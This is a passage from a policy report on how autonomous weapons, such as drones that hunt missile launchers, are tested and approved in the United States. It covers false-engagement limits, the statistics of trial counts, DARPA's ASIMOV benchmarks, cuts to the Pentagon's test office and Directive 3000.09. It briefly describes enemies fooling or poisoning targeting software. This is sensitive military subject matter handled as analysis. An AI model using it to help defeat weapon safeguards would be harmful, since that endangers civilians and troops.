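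The hazard table in MIL-STD-882E covers the relevant harm, since it puts a mishap that kills someone in its most severe category. The standard rates the risk of such a mishap as "serious" if its probability over the item's life is between one in a million and one in a thousand, and "medium" if it is below one in a million. The rating helps determine how senior the official who accepts the risk must be, so the table does not set a level that every weapon has to meet.

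Applying the standard's lowest probability band to target selection would be extremely demanding. An aircraft that observed 10,000 civilian objects during its life would need a false engagement rate of about 1 in 10 billion per object to keep the chance of any false engagement below one in a million. Because engineers can't estimate the failure probability of software from past data as they do for hardware, the standard ranks software by how much control it has and how severe a failure would be, then prescribes how thoroughly to analyse and test it. That approach could apply to an autonomous weapon, but it would set requirements for analysis and testing rather than for the weapon's error rate.

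### What else the requirement has to contain

Error rates mean little without the conditions under which they hold. The table shows what a fuller requirement might contain for a drone that hunts truck-mounted missile launchers. All the values are invented.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Operating limits | Missile launchers only, inside a defined area of 100 square kilometres, in daylight and clear weather, for 30 minutes and at most two attacks |
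| False engagement rate | At most 1 in 1,000 for each class of civilian vehicle |
| Precision | At least 95%, at the lowest base rate the commander expects |
| Recall | At least 70% |
| Calibration | When the software reports 95% certainty, it is right at least 95% of the time |
| Surrender and injury | Detects clear signs in at least 99% of test cases and holds fire |
| Doubt | Holds fire or asks an operator |
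| Deception | Meets the same limits against disguises and decoys devised by an opposing team |
| Records | Stores the images, scores and reasons behind every decision to fire or hold fire |

At a base rate of 2 percent, a system that only just met the limits on false engagements and recall would have a precision of 93 percent and so fail the precision requirement. It would need either better software or narrower operating limits.

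**Operating limits.** A commander can raise the base rate by confining the drone to an area that civilians have left, and can limit the damage from an unknown flaw by capping the number of attacks. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a bill that U.S. Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June, would require limits on time, area and targets that the system could not widen without human authorisation. The bill's design rules do not set an error rate.

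The bill would also limit uncrewed platforms that lose communications to engaging targets that an authorised operator has already selected. This would rule out a drone that selects its own targets after jamming cuts its link.

**Surrender and wounds.** The law protects fighters who surrender or are badly wounded. *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) therefore proposes that testers check whether a system that targets people can tell when someone is wounded, surrendering or otherwise out of action, and whether it can assess the surroundings.

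Nardacci (2026), in *Lawful Operational Safeguards in AI Systems*, suggests measuring recognition of surrender, too, by precision and recall. He describes a drone that detects a man raising his hands but can only report him as "still present in threat zone", because its designers gave it no category for surrender. The operator then authorises an attack without knowing that the man may be protected.

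For surrender, the consequences of the two errors are reversed. Missing a surrender may kill a protected person, while wrongly detecting one usually only loses a target, so recall matters more than precision. Nardacci adds that recognition has to be fast enough to stop the attack, and that developers need labelled examples from realistic settings. Those may be hard to collect because surrender is rare and people do it in many ways, and enemies may also fake it.

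**Abstaining.** A system doesn't have to put every object into one of two categories if it can hold fire or refer the case to a person. Suppose the system in the first example refers 80 of its 98 wrong selections to an operator, along with 40 of its 190 correct ones. Its precision rises from 66 to 89 percent, and its recall falls from 95 to 75 percent. The requirement should count referrals separately, or a manufacturer could improve its figures by leaving all the hard cases to the operator. It should also specify what happens if the operator doesn't answer. *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2021) recommends designing systems to fail safely, which for a drone that cannot reach its operator would normally mean holding fire.

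Without a minimum recall (the share of valid targets that the drone attacks), a drone could meet every limit on false engagements by never attacking anything. Soldiers who depend on it to destroy a launcher would then be in danger. The minimum is mostly a military choice, but a government that set it very high would push engineers towards looser firing rules.

**Deception.** An average error rate covers the objects a drone happens to meet, but an enemy will look for the ones it misidentifies. Conn and colleagues expect people to change their appearance and behaviour through disguise, camouflage and decoys. A plywood decoy of a launcher may waste only a munition, but disguising a real launcher as a grain truck creates pressure to loosen the software's criteria for identifying targets, which puts real grain trucks at risk. Hall also warns that software lacks the common sense that helps people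 notice faulty data.

Schiff's bill would require records of the target data, the system's decision logic and the operators' actions, in enough detail for a later review. In simulations by Diller and colleagues, logs of what the drone detected and decided let engineers distinguish recognition failures from reasoning failures. Keeping such records is harder for a munition that destroys itself on impact, because it must transmit them first, which may be impossible under jamming. If it can't, its owners will lack records of the attacks they most need to examine.

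### ASIMOV and the measurement of ethical difficulty

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is trying to measure whether a weapon behaves ethically as well as whether it recognises objects. In January 2024 it invited proposals for a two-year programme, described in DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024). The programme funds benchmarks, rather than weapons, to measure how ethically difficult a mission is and how ready a given system is to carry it out.

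The research teams start from the Pentagon's five principles for AI: it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They break each principle down into things a computer can record, such as whether the system checked a list of forbidden targets or estimated the harm to bystanders. They then simulate many versions of a mission, adding difficulties such as poor communications, changed rules of engagement or civilians close to the target. The result is a set of "autonomy readiness levels", modelled on the scale engineers use to rate the maturity of new technology.

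ASIMOV's numerical targets apply to the benchmark rather than the weapon. The benchmark should correctly assess 80 percent of test cases in the first year and 95 percent in the second. When testers vary a case slightly, it should return the right level 68 percent of the time at first and 95 percent later. DARPA also says it wants to study how weapons reason about engagements, not how well their algorithms detect and classify objects. Even if ASIMOV succeeds, it would therefore not replace limits on false engagements.

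DARPA named seven contractors in December 2024 (DARPA, 2024). The programme manager, T. J. Klausutis, said "we don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". The contractors are using different methods. CoVar represents scenarios and the commander's intent as networks of linked facts, which its technology chief, quoted by Duality, called "a new mathematics of ethics". The University of New South Wales leads a team that includes lawyers and psychologists, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025).

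Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, has worked with engineers at Lockheed Martin, another contractor. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposes a score of 0 for an illegal use of a weapon and 1 for the legal minimum, as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers represent percentage improvements, and letters mark ethical merits beyond the law, such as a deliberate effort to reduce civilian deaths. The paper reports no test results, and it is unclear what a percentage improvement on legality would be, since an attack is either lawful or not.

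The most informative results come from the DARPA-funded study by Diller and colleagues, whose team includes the contractor Kitware. They tested a simulated quadcopter that searched for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and marked it as a target. Their framework divides the five principles into 135 observable behaviours, and they ran 215 versions of the mission at 12 levels of difficulty. The drone classified enemies and bystanders well and usually completed its mission, but it often marked targets close to civilians, even in easy versions. They concluded that it should not be deployed where civilians are likely to be present. A single overall score could have hidden this failure.

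Their scoring method can raise a drone's score when it fails a behaviour. Each behaviour has a difficulty from 0 to 100, and the score for a group of behaviours is the lowest difficulty among those the drone performed successfully. Failed behaviours don't count towards the score and only lower a separate "confidence" figure, which is really a pass rate. In their worked example, a drone that succeeds at everything scores 30 with 100 percent confidence. When it fails the easiest behaviour, its score rises to 50 and its confidence falls to 67 percent, so a buyer who looked only at the score would prefer the run with the failure.

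In one example from Diller and colleagues, the pass mark is far below what a firing rule would need. The drone passes if it detects a vehicle in half the camera frames in which the vehicle is visible, and a confidence of 0.35 is enough to count as a detection. That may be reasonable for a search, but it is little help in deciding whether the drone should fire. Diller and colleagues acknowledge that simulation cannot measure some important things, including whether a physical off switch works.

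ASIMOV was planned to last two years, and nearly two years have passed since its contracts were announced. DARPA does not appear to have published programme-wide results or a common readiness scale. Its 2026 budget request still included work on ethical benchmarks for autonomous military systems, according to HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development*.

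## How much testing would show that the requirement is met?

Suppose a government requires that a drone attack no more than 1 in every 1,000 civilian vehicles it encounters. No test can prove that the drone meets this limit, because a drone that exceeds it may still get through a test without mistakes by chance. Testers can only calculate the probability of that happening and make the test long enough that the probability is small.

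### How many trials without a mistake

Let *p* be the true false engagement rate and *n* the number of trials, each of which is one encounter with a civilian vehicle. If the trials are independent, the probability of making no mistakes at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers conventionally reject any value of *p* that makes this probability smaller than 5 percent. The largest value they can't reject, known as the 95 percent upper bound, is approximately

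***p* = 3 / *n***.

If a drone makes no mistakes in a number of trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on its true error rate is about three divided by that number, which statisticians call the "rule of three". After 300 trials without a mistake, the true rate could still be about 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials if the drone makes no mistakes, about 4,740 if it makes one, and about 6,300 if it makes two.

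| Limit on the error rate | Trials needed with no mistakes | Trials needed with one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 93 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,400 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | About 4.7 million |

If the limit applies separately to ten classes of civilian vehicle, testers need 3,000 error-free trials for each class, or 30,000 in all.

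A test this strict also fails many good systems. A drone that errs once in 2,000 encounters errs half as often as the limit allows, but has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a mistake. Even a drone that errs once in 10,000 encounters would fail about a quarter of the time. If testers plan 4,740 trials and allow one mistake, the second drone passes 92 percent of the time. Testers have to fix the number of trials and the number of allowed mistakes in advance, because a manufacturer that could extend the test after each mistake would have more than a 5 percent chance of passing a drone that only just breaks the limit.

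Comparing a machine with people takes a different calculation. If their true error rates are *a* and *b*, each has to face about

*n* = 7.85 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*a* − *b*)²

encounters. The factor 7.85 gives testers an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5 percent chance of reporting one where none exists. For a machine that errs 1 percent of the time and a crew that errs 2 percent of the time, this comes to about 2,300 encounters each, in which the machine would make about 23 mistakes and the crew 46. If the machine's rate were 1.5 percent, the number would be about 10,800 each. If the rates were 0.1 and 0.2 percent, it would be about 23,500.

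Small trials can easily mislead. If the machine makes a mistake in 1 percent of encounters and the crew in 2 percent, there is about a 22 percent chance that neither makes any mistakes in 50 encounters each. An army could then report that the two performed equally well, although the crew is twice as likely to attack a civilian.

Software can label thousands of stored pictures in minutes, so none of these numbers is large for a test that requires only that. Collecting encounters that resemble war and establishing what each object really was is more expensive. An aircraft may pass hundreds of vehicles in one flight, so a few dozen flights could supply 3,000 encounters, but those encounters would have a lot in common.

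### Why the real number is higher

The formulas assume that the trials are independent. Suppose testers film 100 vehicles from 30 angles each and count 3,000 trials. If the software is always right or always wrong about a particular vehicle, they effectively have 100 trials, and an error-free result supports an error-rate limit no lower than 3 percent. If *n* trials include each vehicle *m* times, and the correlation between results for the same vehicle is *ρ*, the effective number of trials is roughly *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*). With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 trials count as about 194 independent trials.

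Test-flying 50 aircraft instead of one would help find faulty cameras and loose wiring. It would reveal much less about the software, because every aircraft runs the same program.

A single flaw can also be rare on the test range and common elsewhere. A drone's software might make only one mistake, which is to take one model of truck for a missile launcher. On the test range, 1 vehicle in 2,000 is that model, so the drone meets the limit, and a test of 3,000 encounters has a 22 percent chance of including no such truck. The army then sends the drone to a district where 1 vehicle in 20 is that model because a local quarry uses it. The false engagement rate there is 5 percent, fifty times the limit, and every drone in the fleet makes the same mistake.

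Testers can't try every combination of conditions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists weather, light, terrain, bystanders, friendly forces and enemy behaviour among the relevant factors, and estimates "billions to trillions of combinations". Combinatorial testing reduces the work by covering every pair of conditions, such as snow with low sun, rather than every full combination. A few hundred tests may then be enough, provided no failure requires three or more conditions at once.

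Recognition software can perform badly in unfamiliar surroundings, as Maven did in Ukraine, and still report high confidence. A test therefore has to include places and weather that the developers left out of the training data, or it will measure performance only where it is likely to be best.

Even an accurate average error rate is of little use when an enemy is trying to deceive the software. Suppose 1 in every 100,000 possible changes to a truck's appearance makes the software mistake it for something else. A test of 3,000 random changes would have a 97 percent chance of missing the problem. An enemy who had captured a drone could try 300,000 changes on a computer, with a 95 percent chance of finding one that worked, and then paint it on every truck. Testers can ask an opposing team to search in the same way and record how long it takes. The result shows how hard the software is to fool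 with methods the team knows, but a more inventive enemy could do better.

ARI also warns of data poisoning, in which an enemy corrupts the data the software learns from. The resulting flaw might appear only when the enemy displays a particular sign, so even a large number of ordinary trials could fail to reveal it.

Software may need to be tested again after retraining, because a change that helps it recognise one vehicle can make it worse at recognising another. An army that retrained its drones every two weeks and tested each version from scratch would need 78,000 error-free trials a year. It could automatically rerun old recordings to check whether the new version still handled familiar cases, but it would need fresh cases to find new weaknesses.

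Repeated attempts also weaken the test. Suppose a company trains 20 versions, each with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 encounters, and tests each one separately in 3,000 trials. Each version has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64 percent. Anyone evaluating a passing result therefore needs to know about the other versions tested.

Some systems may keep learning after deployment. The Pentagon's autonomy guidebook gives the example of a ground vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then learns to avoid brown surfaces, which could make it useless on brown terrain. Its test results would describe only the version tested. For a weapon, the simplest solution is to prevent the targeting software from changing between approved updates.

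### What can reduce the burden

Simulation provides many encounters cheaply, including some too dangerous to stage. Suppose a simulated drone never attacks the wrong vehicle in a million encounters, and a real drone doesn't either when testers repeat 300 of them. The real drone can attack the wrong vehicle only if the simulated one would do the same or if the simulation is wrong about that encounter. The million runs make simulated mistakes very unlikely, but the 300 matching results do not rule out that the simulation is wrong once in 100 encounters. Together they support an upper limit of about 1 in 100 on the real drone's error rate, which the 300 live trials would have supported without any simulation.

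Simulation is more useful for choosing the conditions for live trials. If the simulated mistakes all occur in blowing dust, and dust accounts for 1 percent of expected encounters, about 30 error-free live trials in dust would put an upper bound of 10 percent on the error rate there. Errors in dust would then add at most 1 in 1,000 to the overall rate. This approach requires far fewer live trials, but it depends on the simulation being right about the other 99 percent of encounters, so some live trials in clear weather are still necessary to check it.

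In **silent running**, the software makes its choices during real missions alongside a human crew but cannot fire. This tests it with real weather, sensors and civilians, but when the software and crew disagree, it is hard to tell which was right. Suppose the software errs on 1 percent of civilian vehicles and the crew on 2 percent, independently. An army that treated the crew's decisions as correct would record the software as wrong about 3 percent of the time, and would reject it even though it made half as many mistakes as the crew.

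Somebody has to investigate the cases where the crew and the software disagree, and a sample of those where they agree, because both may have made the same mistake. The crew also chooses where to fly and point the camera, so the software receives different images from those it would collect if it were searching alone. Enemies have little reason to develop ways of fooling software that never attacks them, so silent running provides little evidence of how well the software resists deception.

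**Staged release** starts with a few aircraft and narrow operating limits, which the army widens as evidence accumulates. This assumes that success in the early stages predicts success later, but an error-free record against radars in a desert is very weak evidence of performance against trucks in a town. Letting the drones fire during the early stages also raises a moral problem, because gathering the evidence would endanger people living nearby. A drone that wrongly attacks one in 1,000 civilian vehicles it encounters would attack about ten in its first 10,000 encounters. Requiring an operator to approve every attack during those stages would reduce the danger, but the army would then be testing a slightly different system.

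A related method plots failures against time to predict when the system will reach the required level. If each round of repairs halves an error rate that starts at 1 percent, four rounds should bring it below 1 in 1,000. According to the Pentagon's guidebook, most such models do not account for changes in the environment. The curve is useful for planning the final test but can't replace it.

**Safety cases**, which the Pentagon calls assurance cases, are structured arguments that link a claim about safety to the evidence for it. The claim might be that the drone will attack fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles within its operating limits. Engineers divide this claim into smaller ones about recognition, the boundary of the search area and the means of aborting an attack, and test each separately.

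Testing recognition and a second check separately can save many trials. If recognition errs at most once in 100 encounters, and the second check catches at least nine out of ten of those errors, the combined error rate is at most 1 in 1,000. Testers could show the recognition limit with about 300 error-free trials and the second check's limit with about 30. But they have to run those 30 trials on objects that the recognition software got wrong, and finding them may take thousands of encounters. If they use ordinary objects instead, they are assuming that the second check fails independently of recognition, which is unlikely when both programs use the same camera.

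Johnson and colleagues found that the root causes of failures in AI used for weapons decisions may be hard to detect or predict. They recommend safer designs, extra safety margins and procedural safeguards. A cap on the number of attacks is one such safeguard against faults not covered by the safety case.

Monitoring after fielding can detect problems that arise only in war, but it can be slow. Suppose a change in traffic raises the false engagement rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The chance of seeing at least one mistake would reach 95 percent only after about 300 encounters, by which time there would have been three mistakes on average. Monitoring also depends on recognising mistakes, and in Yemen the Pentagon acknowledged far fewer harmful incidents than Airwars recorded. It is safer to look for changes in what the cameras record, such as an unfamiliar kind of vehicle, and suspend attacks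 before any mistake occurs.

### What the Pentagon's testing rules require

American weapons go through two kinds of testing. In developmental testing, engineers look for faults in a system and check that it meets specifications while it is still being developed. Operational testing is meant to show whether the system will be useful in combat, as the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, explains in *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*.

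The main rules on operational testing of these systems are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect in December 2024. It addresses several of the problems above:

- Testers must keep a separate set of test data that the developers never see. It has to contain examples unlike those in the training data, and it should grow over time.
- Test strategies must include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, and programmes should adapt these to the mission.
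- Live-fire testing, which examines how well a system survives attack and destroys targets, must include data poisoning and attempts to fool the software.
- Testers must check any simulation they use against the performance of the real system and its surroundings.
- Programmes need a monitoring plan and criteria for testing again after fielding. Testers must also support ways to disengage a faulty system or return it to an earlier version.

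The manual also notes that training the same software twice on the same data can produce different models. It tells testers to examine the finished system as well as the model inside it, because compressing a model to fit on a drone's computer may change how it behaves.

The manual sets no minimum accuracy, number of trials or level of confidence. Each programme defines its own required performance. A single error rate would make little sense for both a missile interceptor and a drone that searches for trucks, but the Department could still require every programme to report how certain its figures are. Otherwise, a programme could claim 99 percent precision after 99 correct selections out of 100, although the true figure might be only about 95 percent.

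The manual also covers less than its title suggests. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, and excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward. The Department planned to add these when the test methods matured. The manual will usually cover recognition software, but not a program that learned by reinforcement to decide where to search and when to attack.

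The Department of Defense issued its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* in February 2025 and a developmental testing guidebook for autonomous systems that September. The autonomy guidebook is advisory. It recommends measuring machines against established standards for human operators, but notes that relevant standards may not exist. This advice is hard to follow for target selection because there is no published human baseline.

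The same guidebook recommends certifying systems one task at a time. A drone might earn approval to find radars, then to attack them, and later to attack vehicles. Testers would withhold approval for any task with too little evidence behind it. Each programme would choose its own measures, and the guidebook acknowledges that judging complex decisions can be subjective.

### Cuts to the operational test office

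The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office wrote the manual, oversees operational testing across the armed services and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. Congress created the post in 1983 after scandals over weapons that worked poorly in the field. On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilian staff.

Hegseth's memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), says an internal review found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). In *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon*, however, Albon (2025) cites unnamed sources who said the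 office's plans to oversee tests of Golden Dome, the proposed American missile shield, had partly triggered the cuts.

*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the order's effects. Before the order, the testing office had 126 authorised civilian positions, 106 of them filled. The order reduced the positions to 30, although GAO's breakdown shows 45 by January 2026. The air warfare team, the most relevant to unmanned aircraft, went from 14 positions to 4 and then back up to 6. The testing office also lost its outside analysts, and the interruption cut off access to test data for about two months.

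The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programmes left the list because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, so staff cuts do not explain the whole decline. In February 2026, the list included only 15 of roughly 110 projects on one fast-track route for new weapons (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). The manual still applies to a drone that is off the list, but the independent office does not review its test plans.

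GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Remaining staff told GAO that they had too many programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. The warning comes from people whose own office was cut, and GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with a fault because of the cuts. But it is plausible, particularly for autonomous weapons, because a reviewer needs to understand both the software and the statistics to notice when 3,000 trials should count as only 100.

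In August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross urged Hegseth to reverse the cuts. They complained that by May the Department had still not justified the reorganisation or given Congress the analysis it had required (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). The test office, however, reported in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (DOT&E, 2026) that it had continued to ensure adequate testing and provide independent evaluations.

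GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) gives some support to the Department's case for speed. It found that the Department could test weapons faster and more efficiently by adopting more of the repeated, incremental testing that leading companies use. But those companies also involve testers early, which is harder with fewer testers.

Outsiders can now check less of the evidence. In summer 2026 the office removed its annual reports from public view, including ones that had been available for years. An official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to build profiles of American weaknesses from them, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The concern is reasonable in principle, because an enemy who knew when a drone misidentified vehicles could exploit the weakness. But the reports were already unclassified and widely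 available. On 17 August, POGO found that the files were still on the Department's website with only the links removed, and it then published its own links to them.

The office may shrink further. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). But a Senate committee wants to give it new duties in testing autonomous weapons.

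## What must be shown before the United States approves such a weapon?

Test results protect people only if somebody has to read them and can refuse to approve the weapon. In the United States, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 gives a few senior officials that power. The Department first issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in 2023. Experts told Breaking Defense that the revision clarified the process without adding major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

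### Duties that apply to every weapon

The directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary defines "failure" and "operator" but not this phrase. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a commentary on the annual defence bill, quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who explains that people must take part in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but need not control it manually. A person might assess the surroundings and decide to launch, after which the weapon could act alone.

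On this reading, most of the human judgement comes before launch, even for a drone that will search an area its commander knows little about. The directive has no test for when there is too little human judgement, so officials have to decide case by case.

Testing must also give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that it finishes its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. The weapon must be robust enough to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures". The glossary defines this as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", rather than achieving the lowest possible risk by never firing. Officials must therefore weigh false engagements against missed ones, but the directive does not specify how much worse a false engagement is.

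Some of the requirements address failures that have already killed people. For example, the controls must make clear which actions operators have to take and which the system will take by itself. Confusion over this contributed to a Patriot battery shooting down an American F/A-18 in 2003.

The testing duties apply however the Department buys the weapon, and whether or not the independent test office oversees it. This matters because the office now oversees fewer programmes. But when the office does not oversee a weapon, the service that wants the weapon also plans and runs the operational tests.

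### Two reviews by senior officials

Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons twice. The first approval comes before formal development, which for smaller programmes starts once engineers have reviewed a preliminary design. The second comes before fielding, when the Department makes the weapon available for real operations.

| | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
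| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
| Human judgement | The design allows it | Demonstrations have shown that the controls, tactics and training allow it |
| Time and area | The design keeps attacks within the intended limits, or makes the weapon stop or ask an operator | No separate item |
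| Risk to people and objects that are not targets | The design and planned use take account of it | No separate item |
| Testing | Plans exist to establish reliability to a "sufficient standard" | Tests assess performance in realistic conditions and have shown that engineers can quickly correct unintended behaviour |
| Monitoring | No separate item | A system is in place to detect changes in surroundings, data or use that could cause failures |
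| Law | Preliminary legal review | Full legal review |

Only the second review takes place when there is a finished weapon to examine, but its checklist omits two important items from the first. Officials must verify at the design stage that the weapon will stay within its limits and that its design accounts for the risk to bystanders. The second checklist does not require them to verify either point again after tests have shown how the weapon behaves. The directive's general policy still covers time and area, so a careful reviewer would check those anyway. The testing item requires tests to assess performance but does not set a level that the weapon must reach.

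A drone that hunts truck-mounted missile launchers without a data link needs both approvals if the Department develops and then fields it. If the Department instead buys the finished drone from a company, it would apparently need only the second approval, and the two checks that appear only in the first review might never happen.

Approval covers a particular combination of software, missions, surroundings, targets and expected enemy countermeasures. A weapon needs a new review if any of these changes enough to take it outside what officials approved. Adding fuel trucks to a drone's approved targets would probably require one, and so would moving the drone from a desert to a town. Retraining its software every two weeks is harder to judge, because the directive does not define a substantial change to an algorithm. A software update that gives a remotely piloted drone its first autonomous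 mode also requires a review, unless an exemption applies.

### Exemptions and waivers

Four kinds of weapon do not need senior approval:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, and select only equipment as targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again selecting only equipment;
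- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

Patriot belongs in the second category when it defends a base against missiles under an operator's supervision. The exemption has a sensible purpose, since a crew cannot examine every missile in a large raid. But this kind of weapon produced the best-documented false engagements by an automatic mode. The exemption depends on what a weapon's owners intend it to attack, and Patriot's owners never intended it to attack friendly aircraft. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review.

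The exemption for defending drones is broader, because it is not limited to sudden or massed attacks. An uncrewed combat aircraft could therefore protect another drone over enemy territory without senior approval, choosing its own targets under an operator's supervision. It could shoot down a crewed fighter on the same basis only if the fighter counts as "materiel", a term the directive takes from a Pentagon dictionary. The Department must document why a weapon is exempt. The armed services can ask a working group of Pentagon officials for advice, but the directive does not require them to.

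Any of the four officials involved can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver does not cancel the duties to test the weapon and allow for human judgement, but the three senior officials no longer have to verify that anyone has carried them out.

Basumallik and colleagues describe how Congress has tried to monitor this process through its annual defence acts. The Department must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and report every year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Since the 2026 act, it must also notify the committees of any waiver within 30 days, giving the reasons and the expected duration. The Department need not send an update if a waiver lasts longer than expected, a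 gap that Basumallik and colleagues recommend closing.

A Pentagon spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) would not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The public therefore has little way of knowing what evidence has satisfied the reviewers, or whether they have ever rejected a weapon.

### Why there is no required error rate

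The Department of Defense directive does not specify how often a weapon may attack the wrong target. It assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but lists these among research priorities, with no deadline and no rule that a weapon must meet them before approval. The same official oversees "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that do not use AI. The corresponding requirements for the AI concern the department's ethical principles, and compliance with those is much harder to measure than an error rate. The department's 2024 testing manual does not set minimum thresholds either.

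There are good reasons not to put a single error rate in the directive. It would not suit every kind of weapon, and it could become outdated. Michael Horowitz, the former official tasked with updating the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that it was written to adapt to new technologies. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, thinks an AI policy can be outdated within six months. Basumallik and colleagues raise a similar concern about a separate law on assessing the Pentagon's AI models, because Congress might find it hard to change performance standards once they were law.

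However, vague wording lets officials lower the standard without changing the text. If a drone made no false engagements in 300 independent test encounters, one group of officials might call this "sufficient confidence", while another might demand 3,000 encounters. Both would be complying with the directive, and outsiders would probably never learn that the standard had changed. A numerical standard makes such a change easier to see, though it doesn't prevent it. For example, the Pentagon had to replace a published policy when it abandoned its 1 percent limit on unexploded bomblets.

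The need for flexibility is a convincing reason not to set one numerical limit for all weapons, but it is not a reason to approve an individual weapon without one. The directive could require each programme to propose a maximum false engagement rate under stated conditions and to report how much testing supports it. The three officials would then sign off on that figure. Even if it stayed classified, investigators could later compare it with the weapon's performance in war.

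### The order to rewrite the directive

The June 2026 order NSPM-11 requires an update to the directive within 90 days. Basumallik and colleagues quote its aims, which include keeping up with "the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems" and adopting systems that "respect the chain of command".

Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, quickly objected in a letter to Hegseth, concerned by the short deadline and the memorandum's stated intent to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". He argued that a revision that compressed testing or weakened reviews could lead to autonomous weapons attacking American troops, allied forces and civilians in countries that host American bases. An enemy might even deliberately fool a hastily fielded weapon into such an attack so that the host country would restrict American bases or flights.

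Gallego asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including attacks that result from AI targeting recommendations. He also asked whether allies knew about autonomous weapons in their territory, and whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had anyone working on civilian harm. He wanted answers by 26 June. He had not received a reply when NOTUS reported on the letter the following week.

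Horowitz is less worried about the revision because he trusts the armed forces to prioritise reliability. Soldiers have a strong interest in weapons that do not attack them, but less of a personal stake in the safety of foreign civilians. Their leaders also do not always put reliability first. In his January 2026 strategy memo on AI, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This makes Gallego's concern about compressed testing reasonable, although neither the memo nor the order shows what a new directive would contain.

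The deadline has passed, and the 2023 text is still the latest available. The Department could have revised it without publishing the new version, because the law requires it to brief the defence committees but not the public.

### What Congress might write into law

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive, but only Congress could change a statute. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 defence bill that would put the review process for autonomous weapons into law. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require:

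- supervision by human operators, with enough monitoring data to do it;
- ways to intervene in or end an attack, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control;
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target;
- testing in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt;
- a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The repository could be especially useful, because near misses can reveal a flaw in the software before anyone dies from it.

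The committee's wording, which Bill Sponsor has published as *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), is weaker than this list suggests. Weapons would have to allow supervision and intervention only "to the maximum extent practicable", and supervision during a mission only "when appropriate given system design". The maker of a drone designed to work under jamming could argue that supervision is not appropriate for it. The Pentagon's lawyers would have to reconcile the supervision clause with another that requires personnel to "consistently monitor" every deployed autonomous weapon that uses AI. Such monitoring would be impossible once that drone lost its link.

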